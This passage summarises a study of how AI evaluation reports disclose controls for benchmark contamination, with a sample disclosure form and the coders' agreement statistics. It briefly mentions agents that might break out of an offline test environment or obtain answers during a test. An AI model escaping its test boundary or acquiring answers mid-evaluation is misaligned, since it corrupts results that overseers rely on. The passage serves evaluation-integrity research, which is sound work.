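| Distributional | Unknown | Nobody compared scores on altered versions of the task |
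| Acquired | Unknown | The agent was offline, but nobody monitored whether it broke out |

The last entry follows the form's rules, though it may seem too cautious. An evaluator can mark acquired contamination as controlled for such an agent only if somebody monitored the boundary of the test environment. The form makes missing information easier to notice and lets evaluators honestly answer "unknown" when a developer keeps its training data secret, but it can't prove that an entry is true.

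Angulo and colleagues collected 41 documents, 21 from seven organizations and 20 evaluation papers, to find out how much evaluators already disclose. The final results include 38 of them. Two people from outside the design team recorded what each document disclosed about its first capability score. Only 5% of the documents fully reported controls for direct contamination. Among the 21 documents where the model had some way to find answers during the test, one (5%) fully reported controls for acquired contamination. None of the documents addressed all five types of contamination.

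The exact percentages are uncertain because the two coders often disagreed. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across items, with a median of 0.21. One coder recoded five documents and reached 0.84 against their own earlier answers. On acquired contamination, the two coders gave the same code to only 55% of documents, and many of their disagreements were about whether the question applied.

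The coders agreed on 79% of documents for derivative contamination. The kappa of 0.00 is misleading because they nearly always recorded that a document had nothing about it. No document fully reported controls for this contamination, and only 11% mentioned it, although it is the main risk for a benchmark built from public documents.
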